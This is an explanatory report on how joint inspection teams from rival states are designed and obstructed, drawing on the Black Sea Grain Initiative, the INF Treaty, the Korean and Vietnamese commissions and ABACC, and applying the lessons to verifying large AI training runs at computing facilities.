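# Joint inspection by rival states: design, obstruction and delay, and the case of large computing facilities

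## What is a joint inspection team, and what counts as obstructing it?

Joint inspection is a way for states that do not trust each other to check that they are keeping an agreement. The parties put their own officials into a single team, often with people from a neutral state or an international organisation. The team visits a ship, a factory or a military base to check what one side has reported about it, so nobody has to take a rival's word. But every party that supplies team members, or whose consent a visit needs, can slow the work down without openly refusing it.

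A joint inspection team boarded the cargo ship *Razoni* off Istanbul on 3 August 2022. The ship had left Odesa two days earlier with more than 26,000 tons of Ukrainian corn for Lebanon, the first commercial cargo to sail under the Black Sea Grain Initiative. Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye had signed that agreement in July, with the United Nations as witness, five months after Russia's invasion halted commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Russian and Ukrainian officials therefore inspected the ship together while their countries were at war, alongside Turkish and UN officials. The Turkish Defence Ministry counted 20 people, according to RFE/RL's *First Ship Carrying Ukrainian Grain Passes Inspection, Will Continue To Lebanon*. The Associated Press (2022) described pictures of an inspector reaching into an open container and touching the grain.

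The visit took three hours, according to the Joint Coordination Centre's *Inspection of first commercial vessel under the Black Sea Grain Initiative completed* (2022). The four delegations ran the agreement through the Centre, which was based in Istanbul. The Turkish ministry said the visit took about 90 minutes, perhaps because it and the Centre counted from different starting points. The Centre announced that the crew and cargo matched the information it had received before the ship sailed, and cleared the *Razoni* to continue.

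### Declaration, inspection, verification

The advance information sent to the Centre was a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. Under the Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels*, a ship had to send a form to the Ukrainian port authorities at least 44 hours before it reached the inspection area. The form listed the ship's owner, flag and last port, the cargo and its destination, and each crew member's name and nationality. Ukraine then passed the form to the Centre.

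An inspection is a visit at which people compare the declaration with what it describes. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification more broadly, as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Inspectors supply some of that information, and satellites, seismic sensors and cameras can supply more. Somebody still has to judge compliance, so even a faultless inspection verifies nothing if the people who receive the report never act on it.

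The handbook also classifies inspections by what triggers them. A baseline inspection checks a party's initial declaration, against which inspectors measure later changes. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects a breach. UNIDIR and VERTIC expected challenge inspections to be rare and controversial.

Inspections also differ in who employs the inspectors. In party-on-party inspection, each state sends its own people to the other's sites. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* In institutional inspection, the inspectors work for an international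 organisation. The usual example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which employs its own inspectors.

A joint inspection team, like the one on the *Razoni*, draws its members from two or more of the parties. Using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues divide inspectors into those from the parties, those from a new organisation and those on loan from an existing one. The *Razoni*'s team fits none of these categories well, because the agreement created a new body but most of the team's members represented their own governments. The nearest entry in UNIDIR and VERTIC's glossary is "cooperative monitoring", which includes inspections where each party has a representative.

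### Two positions from which to obstruct

Obstruction is a deliberate act or omission by which a party delays, narrows or prevents an inspection. How a party can obstruct an inspection depends on its role in it.

A state may be the host of the site, in which case it controls the gate, the keys, the records and the electricity, and inspectors see what it lets them reach. Every state that accepts inspectors on its territory has this power, whoever employs them.

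The obstructing state may also be a member of the inspecting team. A member controls some of the people the team cannot go without, and usually has a say in which visits take place and which sites pass. This position is of little use to a rival in party-on-party inspection, since a state that drags out its own visit to the other side's missile base mostly harms itself, but it matters a great deal in a joint team. Russia owned neither the ships off Istanbul nor the anchorage, and it did not run the Ukrainian ports under the agreement. Its leverage came from its places on the teams and at the Centre. *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (Global Issues, 2023), a reprint of a UN News explainer, reports that all parties had to agree on the pace of the work and that each had to clear every vessel on both legs of its voyage.

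A state can be both host and member if two states inspect each other's sites with mixed teams, since each hosts the inspections at its own sites and is a member of every team. Under a professional inspectorate, states can still partly hold the member's position, because governments sit on its governing body. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that under multilateral treaties a challenge inspection needs that body's approval, even though the state under suspicion usually has no right to refuse it.

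### The forms obstruction takes

- Withholding staff. A member sends too few inspectors, or sends them late, or sends none. Where the rules call for someone from every party on board, one absent delegation keeps the whole team ashore. The Maritime Executive's *Russia Shuts Down Ukrainian Grain Shipments with Bureaucratic Delay* accuses Russia of restricting the number of joint teams at Istanbul.
- Refusing named inspectors. Some treaties let a party strike individuals, or everyone of a given nationality, from the list of proposed inspectors. The right exists to limit intrusion, but a party that strikes enough names leaves nobody to send.
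- Disputing paperwork. An out-of-date crew list or a missing certificate is a reason to stop, and either a host or a team member can find one.
- Prolonging each visit. A member opens one more hold or asks for one more document. A host can do the same with a slow escort or a key that nobody can find. At Istanbul the average completed check grew from 2 hours 12 minutes in February 2023 to 4 hours 12 minutes in July, according to the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023).
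- Denying entry. This one belongs to the host. It runs from a locked gate to a single room that the inspectors may not see, and it is the most visible form, so probably the most expensive politically.
- Blocking approval. At Istanbul the team only reported whether it had cleared a ship. The Centre then reviewed the report and told the captain whether to proceed, which left room for an objection after the inspectors had found nothing wrong.

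A party with a veto can also use it before the visit, by withholding registration from a ship, which then cannot be inspected. On 1 June the United Nations (2023) reported that Russia had told the Centre it would limit registrations of ships for one of the three Ukrainian ports for as long as ammonia, a fertiliser ingredient also covered by the agreement, was not moving.

Throughput and backlog show the effect of obstruction and delay. Throughput is the number of inspections the teams complete per day, and backlog is the number of ships, sites or requests still waiting. Neither shows a motive, which the definition of obstruction requires.

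That requirement is harder to meet than it looks. In the autumn of 2022, when ships were backed up off Istanbul, Amir Abdulla, the UN's coordinator for the agreement, blamed rising export volumes and ships that were not ready. gCaptain's *Ukraine Grain Backlog Prompts Call for Faster Ship Inspections* reports that in more than 500 inspections, inspectors had to make 50 second visits because ships were unprepared. A missing fumigation document causes the same delay whether the inspector who notices it is conscientious or under orders to slow ships down.

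Ukraine nonetheless accused Russia of slowing the process on purpose. Russia's ambassador to Türkiye replied that Moscow was sending people to more inspections per day than the deal required, according to Reuters' *Russia denies slowing inspections for Ukraine grain ships* (2022). The reply does not really answer the accusation, since an inspector can turn up every day and still make each visit long, but it does not prove it either. When the evidence shows only that inspections were slow, "delay" is a safer word than "obstruction". The limit on registrations is different because, by the UN's account, Russia itself announced the decision and tied it to a demand.

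Managed access can look like obstruction, but it is entry under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. UNIDIR and VERTIC list examples such as covering equipment with shrouds, switching off certain computers, and letting inspectors into only some areas of a site, perhaps chosen at random. They contrast it with concealment, in which a party illegally hides evidence relevant to the agreement. Putting a cloth over a radar that the treaty does not mention is managed access, but using it to hide a missile that the treaty limits is concealment. Inspectors who may not lift the cloth cannot tell which it is, so the rules must give them another way to find out.

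### Who gains from delay

Whether delay is worth anything to a party depends on what happens while everyone waits.

A clearance inspection is one that an activity must pass before it may go ahead. If nobody may use a new lift in a block of flats until an inspector has signed the certificate, the residents must climb the stairs for as long as the inspector stays away. In a compliance inspection, the activity continues unless the inspector finds a serious problem. A restaurant kitchen, for example, keeps serving dinners between occasional visits from the hygiene inspector, and only a bad finding shuts it, so a cook with mice in the larder has a reason to delay the inspector at the door.

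The grain ships faced clearance inspections. The agreement, which the UN published as the *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, made every merchant vessel subject to inspection at the Turkish strait on the way in and again on the way out. The team confirmed that inbound ships had empty holds and checked outbound ships for unauthorised cargo and people. Each ship sat at anchor until the team had finished. The wait hurt the owner, the buyer and Ukraine, none of whom had any reason to stall. But a member of the team that wanted fewer exports, or wanted something in return for allowing them, could get its way by working slowly.

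In a compliance inspection, delay helps a host that has something to hide. The factory keeps running while the inspectors wait at the gate, and the host can use each day to move evidence or finish the prohibited work. UNIDIR and VERTIC's test of a good verification system is whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act, and delay shortens that time. This is why challenge inspections come at short notice. An honest host has much less to gain from delay, but inspectors disrupt work and may see trade secrets, so a slow host is not always guilty. A foreign member of the team who delays a compliance inspection also helps the host, which makes sense for the host's ally but hardly for its rival.

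Even with the same team and checklist, either side can therefore benefit from delaying a visit, depending on what the rules allow to continue in the meantime.

### Large computing facilities

The same questions would arise if states tried to check each other's work on artificial intelligence. A large computing facility, or data centre, is a building or a group of buildings full of computers, together with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Those that matter here hold thousands of AI chips or many more. These are processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, by adjusting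 the model's internal numbers again and again against a mass of data. Its size is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed that the work really uses, times the duration. With round figures for illustration, 10,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds), perform

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

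More compute has generally produced more capable AI models, and some of their capabilities have military uses. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, or just to tell each other how many chips they had and where, each would want to verify the other's declaration. Finding the chips would not be enough because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same GPU cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use. They are considering a future treaty and leave open whether it is politically possible. Even routine arms control practices would need rethinking, since switching off certain computers during a visit is a small concession at a chemical plant but could be a very large one where the computers are what is being inspected.

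An agreement of this kind could use either type of inspection. If a training run can't start until a joint team has approved it, a rival on the team can delay the run, as a slow inspector can delay a grain ship. If the facility keeps computing during inspections, the host benefits from a long dispute over access. In the example above, the host would have to prolong the dispute for at most 90 days to complete the run.

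## How are inspection bodies with members from rival states put together?

A state can slow an inspection only in ways the agreement leaves open. Negotiators determine those ways before inspections begin, when they decide who picks the inspectors, whether the host may reject any of them, how many must be present, how the body reaches a finding, who sets the timetable, and what happens when a member dissents.

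Five attempts at joint inspection by rival states have both written rules and a record of what happened. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty put American inspectors at Votkinsk. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a commission of four officially neutral countries. Vietnam had two similar commissions, one under the Geneva agreement of 1954 and one under the Paris agreement of 1973. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, since 1991.

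### Choosing inspectors and turning them away

In the simplest arrangement, each state picks its own inspectors. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required every inspector to be a citizen of the inspecting party. When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine agreed among themselves how to divide its inspections at American sites, according to *START and INF Treaty Inspections* (2012). *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), a schedule to a British act of 1991, lets a state include inspectors from other member states in its team.

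In Korea, each side chose countries, whose governments then appointed the officers. The United Nations Command, which had fought for South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice text ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet satellites.

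A host has a fair reason to want a say over who comes, since an inspector can also be a spy. Under the INF protocol, each party sent the other lists of up to 200 names. The host had 20 days to object to a proposed resident inspector, without having to give a reason, and the name then came off the list. For inspectors on short visits, the host had to reply on each name within 20 days. It then had to provide visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of receiving the list. Most arguments about inspectors therefore took place in writing before anybody travelled, and a host that disliked a particular inspector had no ground for turning back a whole team at the airport.

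The host could still have an inspector removed later if it decided that he or she had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory. The host alone made this decision, so it could have abused the rule, but it would have had to remove many inspectors from a list of 200 to leave a team short.

Where the two sides have nominated the member countries, a host that changes its mind about them needs other ways to make them leave. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, recounts that around New Year 1955 South Korea's chief of police encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully", on the grounds that nobody could guarantee their safety.

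### Attendance, votes and dissent

When one state sends its own team to inspect another, the rules on team size mostly limit how many inspectors the host must accept. The INF protocol allowed at most ten inspectors on most visits and 30 resident inspectors. In a mixed team, the minimum number of inspectors matters more, because a member can stop the work by staying away.

The Korean armistice required at least four officers on each inspection team, half from countries nominated by one side and half from countries nominated by the other. A team could split into pairs, with one officer from each half. The commission itself could act only when equal numbers from the two halves were present, so an absence could not let one half outvote the other. But if the Polish and Czechoslovak members both stayed away, the Swedish and Swiss members could not act. The 1973 Paris agreement went further by requiring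 every team to include all four member countries. If a country's representative was absent, that country had to name a replacement immediately, but the rule did not let the other three proceed without one.

Voting rules differed more. Under the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954), from "The World and Japan" Database, the three-member 1954 commission could adopt most recommendations by majority, with the Indian chairman's vote deciding if the votes were divided. It needed unanimity for violations that might restart the war, such as a refusal to withdraw troops or an incursion into the other side's zone. Any member could block action in those cases, as Time's *Terms of Surrender* pointed out when the agreement was new. The 1973 commission needed unanimity for everything.

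A member who loses the argument may still be able to tell somebody. All three of these commissions allowed that, but they gave the dissent very different weight:

- In Korea a team reported as a whole. Individual members could send in their own reports, but these were "informational only".
- In Vietnam under the 1954 agreement, a divided team sent each member's conclusions up to the commission. If the commission then failed to reach a required unanimous decision, it sent a majority report and one or more minority reports to the countries of the Geneva Conference.
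- In Vietnam under the 1973 agreement, a divided commission forwarded the different views to the parties, but these did not count as reports of the commission.

The difference between the 1954 and 1973 rules is partly one of status, but it also changes the effect of a veto. Under the 1954 rule, Poland could veto a decision, but the conference countries would still receive a majority report containing the evidence. Under the 1973 rule, the same veto meant that officially there was no report.

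### Timetable and money

Under the INF Treaty the inspecting party controlled most of the timetable, and the host could not delay an inspection without missing a deadline. For many visits the team named the site only after flying in, and the host had to get the team there within nine hours of the time set for naming it. Briefings on arrival could take up to an hour and the inspection up to 24 hours, with up to eight more if the host's escort agreed.

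The mixed commissions had looser arrangements. In Korea a senior officer from either side could request an investigation, though one side's requests could occupy at most half of the mobile teams, and the commission was supposed to act "without delay". In Vietnam the 1954 agreement let mobile teams move freely along the borders, the coast and the demarcation line, but elsewhere they needed the local command's consent. The 1973 protocol, part of CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973), let each party concerned send an officer to escort an investigation, provided this did not delay it. Unlike the later Istanbul centre, none of these bodies gave every party a say over the daily pace.

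A party can also obstruct an inspection body through its budget. The 1973 protocol charged each of the four warring parties 23% of the commission's common expenses and each of the four member countries 2%. The parties had to approve each new budget, but if they could not agree, the commission kept spending at the level of the old one, excluding one-off purchases, and the parties had to keep paying. The drafters evidently foresaw that a party might refuse to approve a budget, but they provided no similar fallback for the commission's findings.

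### How common each design is

States mostly send their own people. Two write-ups from a research event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026 use the same database of 99 compliance mechanisms, which are arrangements for checking that parties keep an agreement. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) find that the parties check each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements and in 53% of those in multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty does the checking in another 26% of multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body in 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count both kinds of body as institutional inspectors, which they report in 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of bilateral ones.

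They suggest this is because parties find it easier to dismiss a rival's findings as political than those of a neutral secretariat, and because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as the number of parties grows. Two states need two sets of inspections, one in each direction, while thirty states all inspecting one another need 870 (30 × 29).

Institutional bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. That may be right, but most of the institutions are found in multilateral treaties, and negotiators may tend to include challenge inspections in those treaties for unrelated reasons. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations. A right to challenge may also go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues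 remark that states have historically not invoked it when the violator had a great power as its patron.

The counts are even less useful for judging which design works. An arrangement that ran for years and one that was never used each count once. States also choose a design to suit their circumstances, so if party-on-party inspections turned out to have a better record, the reason might be that the two states had fewer quarrels to begin with. Many of the 99 mechanisms share a treaty, so they are not independent cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report 33 treaties and Chennery and colleagues report 31, but their percentages match, so the difference does not affect the comparison between bilateral and multilateral mechanisms.

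The data also cover only 1959 to 2015, so they leave out the Korean commission, the first Vietnamese one and the Istanbul teams, which are among the most useful cases for studying rivals on the same team.

### Votkinsk and Magna: no common finding

On 2 July 1988 Colonel Douglas Englund took 24 American inspectors to the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk. Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived in Magna, Utah, the same day with 21 Soviet inspectors. Each country could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant (Federation of American Scientists, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*).

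The treaty banned the SS-20 missile, which the Votkinsk plant had once assembled, but allowed the SS-25, which it was still assembling. American inspectors at the plant had to tell the two apart. The missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. The inspectors weighed and measured wagons big enough to hold a banned missile, and used imaging equipment to look inside the canisters. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. The Soviet side could not know which one they would pick, so any canister with an SS-20 inside might be opened.

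The Magna plant mattered less because the United States was not producing a missile that looked like a banned one, and the plant had only made rocket motors for one banned missile, the Pershing II. The United States offered the plant for the sake of reciprocity.

The inspectors could do their work even when they and their hosts disagreed. Every month, the team leader gave the host's escort a factual report with the number of relevant vehicles and any measurements. The host could add written comments, one person from each side signed the report, and each government kept a copy. Washington could then interpret the numbers itself. If the two sides disagreed about a wagon, they recorded the disagreement in the report, and the inspectors resumed work at the gate the next morning.

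Inspectors at the gate could still have caused trouble by inspecting each wagon very slowly. The protocol required them to minimise delays to departing vehicles, but reciprocity probably restrained them more, because an American team that held up trains at Votkinsk could expect Soviet inspectors to hold up lorries in Utah.

Inspections under the INF Treaty lasted thirteen years. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that they led to lasting friendships and marriages. This suggests that inspectors and hosts could work together without being on the same team, though it isn't evidence that the missiles complied with the treaty.

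### Korea: two against two

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission began work on 1 August 1953. It had to check that neither side brought extra troops or weapons into Korea. Each side could swap old weapons for new ones of the same type, one for one, but only through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. A fixed team was stationed at each port, and ten mobile teams waited near the commission's headquarters to investigate reported violations.

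In the North the teams saw very little. According to Swiss and Swedish accounts cited by Jonsson, inspectors had to announce checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the railway station at Sinuiju with a party of about 30 and found many boxes of apples. He thought real control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites on both sides instead of five. Most of this was obstruction by the host, which would have defeated a team of any nationality.

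The commission's composition caused further trouble. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit the airfield at Uiju, where it believed North Korea had brought in jet fighters in crates after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to send a team. They argued that one side could reject such a visit, although the armistice did not say so, and complained of a formal mistake in the request. When the team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not its surroundings and found no crates. To find out whether the fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice, the Swiss member asked for the base's flight log, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak side proposed a joint report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so no report went out.

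The commission also deadlocked on requests from the other side. In August the North Korean and Chinese command had asked it to investigate prisoner camps in the South, saying the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross there. The commission sent a team, failed to agree on what the team had found, and submitted no joint report.

From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions much like those in the North. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the commission's activities in the South, and by 12 June all the teams had withdrawn to the border village of Panmunjom. General Robert Gard, speaking for the Command, blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. He pointed out that the North had submitted 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own side had submitted 1,969.

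His complaint had substance, but the Command was not impartial. Its commander had already asked Washington in January 1955 to abolish the commission because it obstructed the Command's military activities. In June 1957 the Command suspended the ban on new weapons, having decided to bring more modern ones into the South. The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the commission "worse than useless" because it could not stop the North's build-up but did inhibit the American response. A deadlocked body seriously disadvantages the side that keeps the rules, which remains bound by them while the inspectors cannot establish that the other side has broken them.

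### Vietnam: a casting vote, then a veto for everyone

The 1954 commission looked better designed on paper. Its members were Communist Poland, anti-Communist Canada and neutral India, according to Clemson University, so India could break a tie on most questions. The teams had equal numbers of officers from each country. The commission could open investigations on its own initiative and report to the Geneva Conference whenever anyone hindered its work.

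But if a party ignored a recommendation, the commission could only inform the conference countries, which had to decide whether to act. The elections that were meant to reunite Vietnam in 1956 never took place, and the war resumed. A better voting rule would hardly have prevented that, since the governments concerned did not carry out the settlement the commission was supervising.

In 1973 the negotiators in Paris returned to a design closer to the Korean one. The commission had two Communist members, Hungary and Poland, and two others, Canada and Indonesia. The chairmanship rotated, and no member had a casting vote. The commission was supposed to cover South Vietnam with dozens of teams, including 26 at local posts and 12 at places such as border crossings and harbours. Every team included all four nationalities and every report needed all four to agree, so Hungary and Poland could keep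 any finding against the North out of an official report, and Canada and Indonesia could do the same for the South.

On 30 May, four months after the signing, Canada announced that it was leaving. Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973) records Sharp's view that such a team had any hope of working only if the two parties had made their agreement sincerely. Iran took Canada's place. The fighting continued until the North won in 1975.

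The protocol allowed a member to leave on three months' notice, and Canada did. Its departure points to another weakness of mixed bodies, which is that members who see no use in the work may leave while those who find the deadlock convenient stay. In Korea, too, Sweden and Switzerland thought the commission inefficient and unnecessary, while Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to keep it.

### Brazil and Argentina: inspecting each other through one agency

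In the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants, but they work for an agency that the two countries own together.

A participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil* that the negotiators first planned for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other country, with no new organisation. The two governments exchanged lists of facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began trial inspections before signing anything binding. They signed the bilateral agreement in July, and it took effect in December.

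That same December they concluded an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that checks civilian nuclear programmes. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991* (1994) lists all four as parties. The IAEA's involvement addresses the worry that two neighbours who inspect only each other might agree to overlook the same things.

ABACC has carried out more than 2,500 inspections, according to a statement on latin-america.jp, which attributes the system's success to trust and reciprocity between Brazil and Argentina. The history supports this explanation, since the two governments had been showing each other their enrichment plants for years before they created ABACC. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation), a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine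 delegation visited Brazil's at Aramar in 1988. These were among the most sensitive places in either country because enrichment can produce material for bombs as well as fuel for reactors. ABACC shows that cross-inspection can last when both governments want it to, but it has never had to work between countries at war or close to it.

### Why states accept the risk of deadlock

| Body | Members | How it reached findings | Result |
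|---|---|---|---|
| INF resident inspectors, 1988 | Up to 30 Americans at Votkinsk and up to 30 Soviets at Magna | No common finding; the inspectors reported and the host could comment | Lasted thirteen years |
| Korean commission, 1953 | Sweden and Switzerland; Poland and Czechoslovakia | Two against two, with no casting vote; individual reports for information only | Split within months; inspections ended in June 1956 |
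| Vietnam commission, 1954 | Canada, India (chair), Poland | Majority on most questions, unanimity on the gravest; minority reports allowed | Could report violations but not stop the return to war |
| Vietnam commission, 1973 | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia, Poland | Unanimity; separate views did not count as reports | Canada announced its exit after four months; war continued |
| ABACC, 1991 | Brazilian and Argentine inspectors | Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, with the IAEA also involved | More than 2,500 inspections |

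The Korean commission had stopped inspecting by 1956, but the Paris negotiators of 1973 chose much the same design because they had few alternatives. A government that distrusts its rival will not accept a report by the rival's officers, and it may not trust outsiders much more. South Korea's government never regarded the Korean commission as neutral, even with Sweden and Switzerland on it. A distrustful government will believe an account from its own officer, or at least a friendly country's officer, who was present at the inspection. That officer also helps protect the government from false accusations, because he or she can contradict a claim that the inspectors found weapons that were not there.

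Host states also have preferences about who inspects them. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command whom Jonsson cites, writes that North Korea and China proposed the neutral commission as a substitute for inspection by the armistice commission, half of whose members were officers of the UN Command. They preferred Swedish inspectors at their railway stations to American ones. According to Iklé, the American side regarded the neutral commission as an essential part of the armistice. Both sides could therefore agree to a mixed body.

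An officer can see what is in a shed and report it to his government without a veto over the visit or the finding. The 1954 agreement came closest to separating reporting from the veto, since a member outvoted on most questions could still put its own account on record. Governments ask for a veto as well because they fear that the other members will combine to find them guilty, but a veto that protects an innocent party from a false finding also lets a guilty party block a true one.

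## What happened to the joint ship inspections in the Black Sea grain deal?

Like the commissions in Korea and Vietnam, the delegations at Istanbul could deadlock over a finding. They could also deadlock over the next day's timetable, because each had a say in which ships the teams would visit. The rate of inspections still rose from about four a day in August 2022 to more than ten in October, but by the first half of July 2023 the teams were completing less than one a day. Russia ended the agreement on 17 July.

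### What the parties signed

The agreement of 22 July 2022, published by the United Nations, required every inspection team to include members of all four delegations at the Joint Coordination Centre. Every ship had to register with the Centre before its inbound and outbound inspections. The three governments promised not to attack the ships or the ports. The agreement lasted 120 days and renewed automatically for the same period unless one of the governments gave notice that it wanted to end or change it.

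The negotiators left out most of the terms that would have set the pace of inspections. The text has no minimum number of teams or inspections, no deadline for registering a ship and no way to settle a disagreement between delegations. It even leaves the size of each delegation to be "agreed upon".

The Joint Coordination Centre filled some of these gaps with its procedures for ships. On paper, a delegation that wanted to hold a ship back after an inspection needed one of the listed grounds: false information about its cargo or crew, unauthorised cargo or people, a silent position transmitter, or an unapproved stop or detour. The procedures list no grounds for refusing to register a ship, so on paper a delegation could object to a new ship without a reason.

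### One ship's round trip

An empty ship that wanted to load corn at Odesa went through six steps on the way in.

1. Registration. The ship's details went to the Ukrainian port authorities, who had eight hours to pass them to the Centre. Ukraine put forward a list of ships every day, according to TimesLIVE's *No Black Sea grain deal ships inspected as Russian deadline looms* (2023). All the parties had to agree before the Centre could register a ship.
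2. Scheduling. At least 24 hours before the ship reached the inspection area, Ukraine sent the Centre its plan of arrivals. The Centre then drew up an inspection plan, for which it again needed every party's agreement.
3. Boarding. Inspectors from all four delegations went out to the ship, which was supposed to have its hatches open and its crew list and tank records ready. Each delegation had to supply somebody.
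4. Report. The team reported the ship as "cleared" or "not cleared". The procedures do not cover what happens if its members disagree.
5. Clearance. The Centre reviewed the report and told the ship and the Istanbul port authority whether the voyage could continue. Each party had to clear the ship.
6. Movement. The ship sailed north to a corridor 111 nautical miles long and three wide, and had to plan its crossing for between 05:00 and 21:00. The delegations told their armed forces, which had to stay at least ten nautical miles away from it. If the forces had no objection, each delegation confirmed that the ship could move safely.

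Once loaded, the ship needed a place on the next day's departure plan. Ukraine submitted this plan by noon, and the Centre had to approve and return it by 16:00. This was the only Centre decision for which the procedures set a time of day. The ship then sailed back to Istanbul for a second boarding, report and clearance.

The UN News explainer gives the general rule behind these steps: "all parties have to agree on the tempo of the operation." The rule applied to Ukraine and Türkiye as much as to Russia. Ukraine also chose which ships to propose, and Türkiye chose where the inspections took place. The UN had people on every team, but it described their role as helping the parties solve problems, and it could not order more inspections.

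### The inspection rate, month by month

The monthly figures come from two updates by the UN coordinator's office, one on 15 June (United Nations, 2023) and the other a month later. For June and July, the separate inbound and outbound rates are the UN's totals divided by the number of days.

| Month | Inbound inspections per day | Outbound inspections per day | Total per day | Exports, million tons |
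|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| September 2022 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.91 |
| October 2022 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 4.24 |
| November 2022 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 2.61 |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 3.74 |
| January 2023 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.02 |
| February 2023 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.39 |
| March 2023 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.93 |
| April 2023 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.79 |
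| May 2023 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.33 |
| June 2023 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| July 2023 (to 14 July) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The inspection rate roughly halved between October and January, stayed near 5.5 until March and then fell again. Bad weather, unready ships and disputes between the parties all contributed to the decline. Inspections also took longer. The average rose from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 3 hours 27 minutes in May and 4 hours 12 minutes in July, although the July figure covers only 11 inspections. The share lasting more than three hours rose from one in ten in January to more than half in May.

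For a while exports held up much better than inspections. Ukraine exported 3.9 million tons on 178 ships in September 2022 and the same amount on 88 ships in March 2023, as the average cargo doubled from about 22,000 tons to about 45,000. *Ukrainian grain ship inspections decreased by half since October* (Keaten, 2023) reports that the Centre attributed the rise in exports in December, when inspections fell, to larger ships. In May only 33 ships left, too few for bigger cargoes to make up the difference.

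Under the agreement, ships carried a total of 32.8 million tons of grain and other food to 45 countries, on 1,003 voyages from the three ports. Thirty-five of the ships had been stranded in Ukraine since February 2022. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used the route to send 725,167 tons of wheat to Afghanistan, Yemen and five African countries.

The teams also seem to have found very little. In October 2022, a UN official told the Russian news agency TASS that more than 740 inspections had turned up no unauthorised crew or cargo (*Joint Coordination Center identifies no unauthorized cargo under grain deal*). The inspections may have deterred smugglers, or perhaps nobody had tried to smuggle anything.

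### A queue at the peak of the inspection rate

Ships began to face long waits while the inspection teams were working at their fastest. In early October, the United Nations (2022) reported that the Centre had increased its inspection teams from two to four, and occasionally five, but that loaded ships were still waiting nine days on average. By 24 October, 113 ships had registered for inspection and another 60 wanted to join (United Nations, 2022).

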